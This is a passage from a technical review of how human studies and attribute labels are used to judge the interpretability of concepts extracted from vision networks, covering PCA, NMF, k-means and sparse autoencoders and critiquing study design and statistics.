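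The choice of photographs doesn't obviously favour one method either, because the same rule applied to all three. To make sure the concept was visible, the researchers took each question's photograph from the 10% of test images that scored highest for the target concept. If they ranked images within each class, these were the top five of 50 photographs on ImageNet and the top three of about 29 on CUB. The published accuracies therefore describe strong examples of each concept, and people might do worse on typical photographs, where the concept is fainter.

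The way ICE displays concepts is a more serious problem for the comparison. ICE shows only the photographs with the highest scores, which makes sense for NMF and k-means, where a score of zero means the concept is absent. But a PCA component has two ends. In the example above, the first component runs from "eyes only" to "mouth only", and ICE would show just one of them. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary, and participants never saw the negative end, even if it was clearer.

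The sign also affects which concepts become candidates. Reversing a PCA component reverses the sign of its weight in the class score. If the researchers ranked the weights with their signs, they could have left out a component whose negative end strongly supports the class. If they ranked them by absolute value, the displayed photographs could show the end that counts against the class.

The highlighting has a similar flaw. It marks patches whose scores are above the midpoint of the range in that photograph. For an NMF concept whose lowest score is zero, these are the patches with more than half the maximum amount. But if a PCA component runs from −6 to 2, the midpoint is −2, so a patch with a score of −1 is highlighted even though it has a negative amount of the concept. This may be rare in the top-ranked photographs, where most patches should have high scores, but it could make the examples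 less clear. PCA's mean may also contain features shared by the whole class, and ICE does not display the mean as a concept.

Any of these display problems could have lowered PCA's score in all three settings. They don't affect the comparison between NMF and k-means, because neither produces negative codes. The study shows that PCA's concepts are hard to recognise in ICE's display, but it doesn't show how well people would recognise them if they saw both ends of each component.

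*Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) hints that using both ends of a PCA component may not be enough. It assigns each pixel to the component with the largest absolute score, so negative scores count as much as positive ones. In one example, k-means with three clusters separated hair from flowers, but PCA with three components did not. Adding components beyond six barely changed the PCA segmentation. However, this rule gives both ends of a component the same colour, which could merge "eyes only" with "mouth only". The evidence is also limited to a visual comparison of a few images.

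### Related experiments with people

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with new participants. An earlier experiment included PCA and k-means but not NMF, and found almost no difference between them. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the paper that introduced ConceptSHAP, used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, five of which determined the correct labels. Each of its 20 participants tested two of five methods, so eight people tested each method. For every concept, they looked at ten example patches and chose the shape that the patches had in common. On average, they identified 3.875 of the five relevant shapes with PCA, 3.75 with k-means, and all five with the paper's own method.

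A test with eight people and five simple shapes is weak evidence about photographs of birds. The shapes also appeared independently of one another, unlike the parts of an animal, and the dictionaries were not limited to one class. Even so, the result suggests that PCA's poor performance in the ICE study depends partly on the images and the task.

In a later study from the same university, *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) reused ICE's concepts on CUB. They extracted concepts only with NMF and compared two ways of presenting them. ICE's linear explanation lists each species' concepts and their weights, while TreeICE arranges the concepts in a decision tree. At each step in the tree, a user checks whether the photograph is similar to a concept, such as a yellow body, and follows the matching branch, until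 they reach a species.

After removing incomplete and very fast responses, the researchers had 70 participants, 35 for each explanation. Each person saw six photographs and predicted which of four species the network would choose. Participants were right 74.7% of the time with the tree and 62.8% with the linear explanation, a difference of less than one question out of six. The researchers report p = 0.02 from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.045.

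The tree was easier to use but less faithful to the network. On average, its predictions matched the network's 78.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the linear explanation. These averages cover a range of dictionary sizes and numbers of species, so the gap may have been different in the four-species version that participants used. Still, people again performed better with the explanation that agreed less with the network, and this time both explanations used the same extraction method.

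Mutahar and Miller overstate the ICE study's results when they summarise it as showing that ICE's concepts are more interpretable than ACE's. The study compared NMF with a k-means baseline, not with ACE itself, and NMF did significantly better in only one of the three settings. Miller also co-wrote the ICE study, so Mutahar and Miller's own study, TreeICE, would not be a fully independent replication even if it had included PCA and k-means.

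### Comparisons without participants

Other papers have compared the three methods, or close variants, without asking people to judge the concepts, and they disagree about which is best. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an automatic measure to score each direction by how similar its top five images were. They used an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. K-means scored higher than PCA and NMF. They had checked their approach against human judgements of single neurons, but not of the directions these methods produce.

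*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) favoured semi-NMF, based on examples from a model that processes both images and text. The words associated with different concepts hardly overlapped for PCA but overlapped heavily for k-means. The k-means result fits the geometric explanation of why its concepts can be hard to tell apart. But distinct concepts need not be meaningful, since the paper judged semi-NMF better than PCA at producing concepts that were both.

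*Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* uses k-means instead. With 20 concepts per class, the three methods gave almost the same classification accuracy, between 99.25% and 99.39%, and k-means had the sparsest codes, which the paper treats as a sign of interpretability. But k-means will nearly always have the sparsest codes, because it allows only one active concept per activation. In the ICE study, people matched NMF's less sparse concepts at least as accurately as those from k-means.

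## Designing a study with human participants

In the ICE study, participants had to match a highlighted patch to one of five concepts. Other studies use different tasks, and a concept can do well on one task and badly on another. For example, two concepts that both show striped wings may each be easy to name but hard to tell apart. Before recruiting participants, an evaluator should therefore decide what people ought to be able to do with a concept.

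### Six tasks and their shortcuts

In most tasks, a participant who doesn't understand the concept will still get some answers right by guessing. A shortcut is a clue that lets the participant do better than guessing without understanding the concept.

| Task | What it measures | Chance level | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder among five crops | Whether a concept's examples belong together | 20% | Spotting an odd colour |
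| Choose which of two new images activates the concept | Recognition | 50% | Ruling out the wrong image |
| Click where the concept is active | Location | Average score of a random click | Clicking on the main object |
| Describe the concept freely | Naming | Average score of a description of some other concept | Naming the main object |
| Predict the model's output | Use | 50% for two classes, 25% for four | Classifying the image oneself |
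| Rate satisfaction | Opinion | None | Favouring clear or familiar pictures |

A control group can show how much a shortcut contributes. Its members answer the same questions with the information about the concept removed or scrambled. In the prediction task, they would see the photographs without explanations. If a bird classifier is right 84% of the time, an expert birdwatcher who ignores the explanation will predict its answer 84% of the time, far above the nominal chance level.

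A dictionary from an untrained network is a suitable control for the intruder task. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, the concepts mostly grouped crops by colour. People could probably find many intruders among such crops, even though the network had learned nothing.

Satisfaction ratings are harder to correct, because nobody knows what rating a person who understood nothing would give. They can be worth collecting to measure how people feel about an explanation, but the ICE study showed that they cannot replace accuracy.

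### The forced-choice task

The task with two new images comes from research on single units, the individual channels of a network. Borowski (2020) used it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Participants guided by these images chose the right photograph 82% of the time. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when guided by real photographs that strongly activated the unit.

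*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other, nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and the task is to pick the one that activates the unit more. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and at least 63 people per network answered 40 questions each, so every unit received 30 answers.

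When participants were guided by real photographs, their accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. But this was the easiest version of the task, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photographs.

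*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), identifies a shortcut in this design. If the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can choose the correct photograph by elimination, having learned only that the unit does not respond to corn.

To measure the effect, the researchers reran the task for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers from 46 people).

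| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Zimmermann and colleagues' figures put ResNet-50 ahead by three points. Subtracting each network's own baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead by about the same amount, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. (They give ViT-B/32's advantage over its baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded figures.)

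However, subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline, because it has more room to improve. The correction for guessing from the five-way matching task avoids this. With a baseline of *b* in place of 20%, the share of questions in which participants recognise the unit is

(accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This puts the two networks within a point of each other (last row of the table). The control therefore undermines the published order but does not establish the opposite one. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves found that most differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant.

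### Clicking and describing

For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. The first tests what they call localizability, by asking participants to click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a concept to be active. The second tests what they call semanticity, by asking participants to describe the concept in a short phrase and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

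The study tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and the similar SigLIP) are foundation models, which are trained for general use. All four are the size of ViT-B.

The concepts came from sparse autoencoders trained on ImageNet, with 3,840 concepts for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models. To find comparable concepts in every model, the researchers chose one photograph for each of 559 broad categories. For each photograph, they took the three concepts that contributed most to a classifier trained on top of the model. Some concepts came up more than once, so the number of different concepts ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

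Participants saw each concept as a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active. The researchers recruited about 440 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heatmap of the new photograph. They made the heatmaps with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the concept's activation changes. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let *m* be the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is

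- 0.5 × p/m, if *p* is less than *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If a concept responds only to a bird's beak, 80% of the pixels might be below average, and a click on a pixel with a higher value than 95% of the image would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875.

A random click doesn't always score 0.5 on average, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. The click lands on a below-average pixel with probability *m* and then scores 0.25 on average; otherwise it averages 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.5 for a heatmap with half its pixels below average but only 0.35 for the beak, so the scale slightly disadvantages compact concepts.

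A bigger concern is that participants could do well without looking at the explanation, by always clicking on the main object in the photograph, such as a bird. The concepts in this study are the ones that matter most for classifying each photograph, so many of them probably lie on that object. The paper reports no control group for this task, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from such clicks.

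The descriptions have two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the concept's most active spot in the nine photographs. It averages 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong concept. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, measured with a language model that compares sentences.

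Using crops instead of whole photographs makes it harder for a description to score well by naming only the main object. For one concept, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" had the same plausibility score on whole photographs, 0.312. On crops, the more specific description scored higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.261.

### Human scores beside reconstruction quality

The table gives each model's median scores, except for confidence, which is an average. Localizability is scored from 0 to 100. The last column comes from the paper's appendix and shows how well each SAE reconstructs its model's activations.

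| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | SAE R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 0.715 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 0.715 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 0.802 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 0.821 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 0.726 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 0.896 |

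ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. DINOv2 ranked last on localizability and agreement, but participants were most confident about its concepts, so a study that measured only confidence would have ranked it first.

SAEs with better reconstructions (higher R²) tended to produce less clear concepts. SigLIP's SAE has the highest R² and the lowest plausibility, while the SAEs for the two models trained on labels have the lowest R² and the highest plausibility. Across the six models, the rank correlation with R² is −0.77 for localizability, −0.94 for plausibility and −0.49 for agreement, where −1 would mean exactly the opposite order.

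Colin and colleagues included R² to rule out poor SAEs as the reason the foundation models scored badly. The figures make that explanation unlikely. ViT-S and ViT-B have almost the same R² but differ by 5.7 points in localizability, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by almost nine points with only a small difference in R².

R² depends partly on the network, so the negative correlations don't show that better reconstruction makes concepts harder to understand. To isolate the effect of reconstruction, an evaluator would have to fit several dictionaries with different reconstruction errors to the same network and test them all with human participants. This study fitted one kind of SAE to each model, always with 38 active concepts per patch.

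Stability was no better as a guide to interpretability. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start, 83.7% of DINOv2's concepts had a close match in the new dictionary, the highest share of any model. Counting only matched concepts changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

### What six models can show

The study provides good evidence about these particular models and SAEs, because each score covers hundreds of concepts. But some of the gaps in localizability depend on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another way of making heatmaps, ViT-B stayed first but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

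The evidence comparing types of model is much weaker. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation-style training itself makes concepts less interpretable, but only one label-trained model, ViT-B, is the same size as the foundation models. Another label-trained model of that size might have scored lower. The concepts may also have favoured ViT-B, because the researchers chose them by importance for ImageNet classification, which is close to the task label-trained models learn.

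Six models are also too few to rule out a relationship between interpretability and performance on other tasks. Colin and colleagues report that the two are unrelated because none of the correlations were significant. For ImageNet accuracy and localizability, the correlation was −0.48 (p = 0.33). With six models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.93 to 0.54, which is compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. All six correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were negative, which hints at a trade-off.

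The strongest positive result concerns locality, the degree to which a concept is active in a small part of the image. It correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The paper reports more than 30 such correlations, so one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance, but the link with plausibility (p < 0.001) is too strong to dismiss as chance. The link with localizability results partly from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality, illustrate the concepts and score the clicks. It would take an experiment to show that training a model to have more local concepts makes them easier to understand.

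### Telling one concept from another

The CRAFT paper includes an earlier experiment with the intruder task. Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops from one class, four from the same concept and an intruder from another concept. They also tested sub-concepts, which CRAFT finds by taking the crops that most strongly activate a concept and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. The participants were 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, all unpaid volunteers, and each looked for 15 intruders among concepts and 15 among sub-concepts.

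Experts found 70.2% of the intruders among concepts and 74.8% among sub-concepts, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). Non-experts found 61.1% and 67.0% (p = 0.043). All four rates are well above the 20% expected from guessing, which means that many of CRAFT's concepts are visually coherent.

In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. But a sub-concept is a smaller group of similar crops, so it will usually look like the better match. Showing that CRAFT's sub-concepts are meaningful would have required comparing them with equally small groups formed in a simpler way, such as by colour.

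Intruders can be easy to find even when a dictionary contains several near-copies of the same concept, as long as the intruder doesn't come from one of the copies. The matching task is a better test for near-copies. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses the matching task to compare its method, HU-MCD, with ACE and MCD. HU-MCD segments images with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, then groups the segments into concepts.

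The study covered ten ImageNet classes. Each of the 41 participants answered 15 questions like those in the ICE study, five for each method. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described each one in one or two words. The second-to-last row gives the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, and the last row gives the average similarity between descriptions of different concepts in the same class.

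| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Similarity, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The results for MCD show why one task is not enough. Participants recognised half of its concepts, slightly more than for ACE, but matched regions to them little better than chance. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were also almost as similar (0.38) as their descriptions of the same concept (0.41). Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts within a class look very much alike.

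HU-MCD's lead is large, but the chance level is uncertain because the paper does not specify how answers were scored. Participants could choose up to three concepts per question, or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone choosing three at random would be right 60% of the time. There was apparently no partial credit, since the percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 205 (144, 88 and 64). The rule was the same for all three methods, and people probably chose several concepts most often when they were unsure, which would have helped ACE and MCD more than HU-MCD.

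The study doesn't show which part of HU-MCD caused the improvement. The method differs from MCD in how it segments the images, how it feeds the segments to the network and how it displays the result. A neatly outlined object is easier to recognise than a blocky patch, so some of the gain may come from the display. HU-MCD also had lower errors than MCD in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, so improving interpretability need not reduce faithfulness.

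### Predicting the model's output

People can recognise a concept without learning anything useful about the model. Fel and colleagues tested for this by having participants predict the answers of three classifiers: a biased one for huskies and wolves, one for leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and one that confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with explanations and the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. After exclusions, between 22 and 32 people remained for each combination of concept method and classifier.

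The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped people in the first two situations, and it helped more than ACE did. In the third, people did worse with CRAFT or ACE than with no explanation, and none of the heatmap methods in the comparison helped.

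The paper divides each accuracy by the accuracy without explanations and calls the result utility. CRAFT's utility is 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves. These numbers are hard to compare because a perfect score would be 1.62 for huskies and wolves but 1.33 for leaves. CRAFT closed 86% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for huskies and wolves, and 44% for leaves. The paper lists new participants only for the concept-based methods, so the baseline apparently comes from the earlier study that introduced the test. Differences between the two groups of participants could therefore explain part of the gain.

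### How many concepts people can handle

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of the explanation. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups received explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", to account for a classifier's prediction about a scene. Participants in these groups ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph and then chose which of four classes the classifier had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

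| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photograph that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

People missed more concepts as the list grew longer. They also spent less time on each concept, 2.2 seconds with a list of 8 and 1.4 seconds with a list of 32. The first row doesn't count concepts that people ticked by mistake, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%. A study like this should also report these false alarms.

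For the concept groups, the researchers calculated each prediction from the boxes the participant ticked, adding up the concepts' weights for each class. They used only photographs where the correct boxes led to the model's answer, so any score below 100% came from mistakes in recognising concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts have little or no advantage over examples, but their study, with about 31 people per group, is too small for us to be sure of this. If the published standard deviations are across participants, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead is about −9 to 18 points.

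They also recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a separate preference question, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Recognition dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, so a shorter list may be better when accuracy matters. The concepts in this study had names, and people might manage fewer if they had to work out each concept's meaning from example images. An SAE like the ones in Colin and colleagues' study activates 38 concepts in a single patch, so an explanation of its output has to omit most of them.

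### More concepts or more answers per concept

Suppose an evaluator can afford *B* answers and wants the average score of a whole dictionary. With *n* concepts and *t* answers for each, B = n × t. Let C be the variance between concepts' true scores and E the variance of a single answer around its concept's score. If the answers are otherwise independent, the variance of the average is

C/n + E/(n × t) = (t × C + E)/B

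For a fixed budget, this is smallest when *t* is 1, so it is better to ask one question about each of 1,000 concepts than ten questions about each of 100.

Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a pilot study with 80 units from DINOv2. They drew smaller samples from the results and measured how much the average varied between samples. The standard deviation was 0.029 with 10 units, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. The last figure is too low for a real dictionary, because 60 units are most of the 80 and their average can't differ much from the overall average. If the samples came from thousands of concepts with the same spread, the standard deviation would be about 0.013 for a sample of 60 and 0.003 for a sample of 1,000.

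The pilot also showed that adding photographs is more useful than collecting more answers about the same photograph. With one answer about one photograph per unit, the standard deviation was 0.038. Collecting three answers about the same photograph reduced it to 0.028, and collecting one answer about each of ten photographs reduced it to 0.008.

An evaluator who wants to score individual concepts, for instance to find the worst ones in a dictionary, needs a different design, with many answers per concept. One answer gives almost no information about a concept. Even with 30 answers, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the estimated accuracy for a unit with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

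### Random or top-ranked concepts

Evaluators can test a random sample of concepts or only the top-ranked ones. A random sample represents the whole dictionary, including concepts that hardly affect the output, whereas the top-ranked concepts are the ones a user of the explanation would see. Either choice can be justified, but results from one will not be comparable with results from the other. Zimmermann and colleagues tested random units, while Grobrügge and colleagues tested only the ten most influential concepts of each class.

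Models can also differ in how often their concepts recur, which a ranking may not show. In Colin and colleagues' study, the same number of selections produced 1,305 different concepts for ViT-B but only 545 for CLIP, so a typical CLIP concept counted more than twice as much towards the model's score. The researchers also excluded concepts that were active in more than 10% of patches. That is reasonable for a study of specific concepts, but widespread concepts may be among the hardest to understand, so the published scores could be too high for the dictionary as a whole.

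Researchers face the same decision when choosing test photographs. The ICE study used only photographs with high codes. Adding some with moderate codes and some with a code of zero would show whether a concept's name fits in general.

### Catch trials and exclusions

Online studies attract some people who click through without reading. Catch trials help identify them by asking questions that anyone paying attention should get right, regardless of how they interpret the concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues mixed five catch trials into every 40 real questions, and Colin and colleagues required participants to pass all four of theirs. If each catch trial has two options, a person answering at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four in a row.

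The evaluator should fix the exclusion rules before seeing any results, and the rules should not depend on the score under study. Colin and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice or catch trials or who took far more or less time than average. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone with fewer than 20% correct matches, as the ICE study did. Excluding low scorers removes careless participants, but also careful ones who could not understand the concepts, and their answers are part of the result. Strict practice questions can have a similar effect if they require people to interpret a concept correctly. The report should give the number of people excluded from each group and the results with and without them.

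### The participant as the unit of analysis

Forty answers from one person are not as informative as one answer from each of 40 people, because some people are more careful or more skilled than others. If each person gives *q* answers and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (q − 1) × r

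In the control for the forced-choice task, Colin and colleagues tested the results as if every answer were independent, which puts ViT-B/32's 53.6% at 3.1 standard errors above chance. But each person answered 40 questions, and a correlation of only 0.04 between answers from the same person would multiply the variance by 2.6. ViT-B/32's result would then be 1.9 standard errors above chance, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. ResNet-50's 60.0% would still be about six standard errors above chance.

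The simplest solution is to calculate one score per participant for each method they test, then compare those scores. If everyone tests every method, as in the HU-MCD study, the evaluator can compare each person's scores across methods, which removes the differences in skill between people. A study with separate groups needs more participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, as they did for k-means in one setting of the ICE study, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 31 people per group, compared with the roughly 17 per group in the ICE study.

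Answers about the same concept are correlated, as are answers from the same participant, so the analysis needs to account for both. Adding participants can't make up for asking everyone the same small set of questions, as the ICE study did. Grobrügge and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant a different selection from 300 questions. A regression with random effects for both participants and concepts can then estimate how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

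## Using annotated attributes in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, so they usually cover only a sample of a dictionary's concepts. CUB's attribute labels allow a cheaper test. If a concept is active in the photographs labelled "striped belly" and inactive in the others, people would probably recognise it as a striped belly. An evaluator can check every concept in a large dictionary this way, but only for the attributes that CUB labels.

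### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used labels in this way to score single units of image networks. Its labelled collection, Broden, covers about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), a shorter account of the method, explains that Broden combines several existing datasets and that most of its labels mark individual pixels.

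For each unit, the method marks the area of an image where the unit is strongly active and compares it with the labelled area. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a wing covers 80 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. The usual threshold for giving a unit a label is only 0.04, which two areas of equal size reach if they share about 8% of their pixels.

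*GAN Dissection* (2018) checked such labels against people's descriptions of 512 units in a network that generates pictures of living rooms. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, and for 201 units at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these, and 104 of its labels matched the word people had used. When other people rated the 154 labels, a majority accepted 149 of them. The automatic labels were therefore usually good, but the method gave no confident label to the other 47 units that people had named consistently.

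### Matching an attribute to concepts

Klotz and colleagues apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 concepts on CLIP and DINOv2, using one activation per photograph. They tested four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active concepts:

- TopK keeps the 32 largest codes for each photograph.
- BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of photographs.
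- Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each concept.

The limit of 32 is the average number of attributes labelled in a CUB photograph. The other dataset, COCO, contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

The first step is to binarise the codes, so that a concept counts as active in a photograph if its code is above zero. The evaluator then compares each concept with each attribute by the F1 score:

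F1 = 2 × hits / (photographs with the label + photographs where the concept is active)

A hit is a photograph with the label in which the concept is active. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs have the label "striped belly", and three concepts have these made-up counts:

| Concept | Active in | Hits | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| B | 180 | 90 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

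Matching the attribute to a single concept by F1 would select B, although half of the photographs that activate it have no striped belly. But an SAE may have split the attribute across several concepts, so Klotz and colleagues also match it to a small group. They build the group with F0.5, a variant of F1 that penalises a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss:

F0.5 = 1.25 × hits / (0.25 × photographs with the label + photographs where the concept is active)

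This selects A first. The method then sets aside the 50 labelled photographs where A is active and looks for the concept that best matches the other 50. If all of C's hits are among those other 50, C scores 0.87 and the method adds it to the group. The group counts as active when either concept is active. If the two concepts' false alarms don't overlap, the group has 90 hits in 105 photographs and an F1 of 0.88. Adding another concept with five new hits and 35 new false alarms would lower the F1 to 0.78, so the search stops. Klotz and colleagues normally allow up to three concepts in a group.

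Groups of concepts score much higher when the concepts are chosen to complement one another. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 concepts on COCO, groups of up to ten chosen this way scored 0.34 after the adjustment for chance described below, compared with 0.08 for groups of the ten concepts with the best individual F1 scores.

Chance matches are common because the method picks the best of many candidates. Even a concept active in every photograph would have an F1 of 0.18 for "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues therefore repeat the matching with an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score. If the untrained SAE reached 0.30 in the example, the adjusted score would be 0.58. The published figure is an average over all attributes. The untrained score rose with dictionary size on both datasets and for both networks, so unadjusted scores would favour large dictionaries.

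### Editing one attribute

A concept can match an attribute's label without responding to the attribute itself. For example, a concept that responds to the head of a species with a striped belly will be active in many photographs labelled "striped belly", even when the belly is out of view. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to change one attribute in a photograph while keeping the bird's identity, pose and background the same. Their synCUB dataset contains 2,933 pairs of original and edited photographs. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs, the edit removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene.

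Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched concepts switch on or off as they should. Suppose an evaluator edits 100 photographs to replace a solid belly with a striped one, with these made-up results:

| Matched group | Active before | Active after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly | 10 | 70 | +0.60 |
| Solid belly | 85 | 45 | −0.40 |

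TAPAScore is the change for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one, which here is 0.60 − (−0.40) = 1.00. The maximum is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. A group that is always active doesn't change, so it scores zero.

### Trained and untrained SAEs

To check the measures, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random codes. The matching scores were clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random codes on both CUB and COCO, and TAPAScore was almost zero.

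Other measures did worse. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a concept are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or random codes. FMS, which uses a predictor trained to link concepts to attributes, separated them on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which measures whether photographs with similar activations also have similar codes, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to preserve the distances between points, so an SAE can keep similar photographs together without having learned any concepts.

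Passing this check shows that a measure responds to training, but reconstruction error would normally pass too, because a trained SAE reconstructs activations better than an untrained one. The check also pools SAEs of all types and sizes, which can hide individual failures. With 128 or 256 concepts, for example, the JumpReLU SAEs trained on DINOv2's activations for COCO matched the object labels barely better than an untrained SAE.

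### Larger dictionaries and reconstruction loss

Klotz and colleagues fitted dictionaries of six sizes to the same network, so their study can compare reconstruction and interpretability more directly than one that fits a single dictionary to each network. The table shows how the results for CLIP changed as the dictionary grew. The loss is the reconstruction error on test images, and the matching score is adjusted for the untrained SAE.

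| | Reconstruction loss | Matching score | TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, TopK | No rise reported | Rises to 2,048 concepts, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CUB, BatchTopK | Rises | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score |
| CUB, Matryoshka | Rises | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score |
| COCO, TopK | Falls | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
| COCO, BatchTopK | Falls | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
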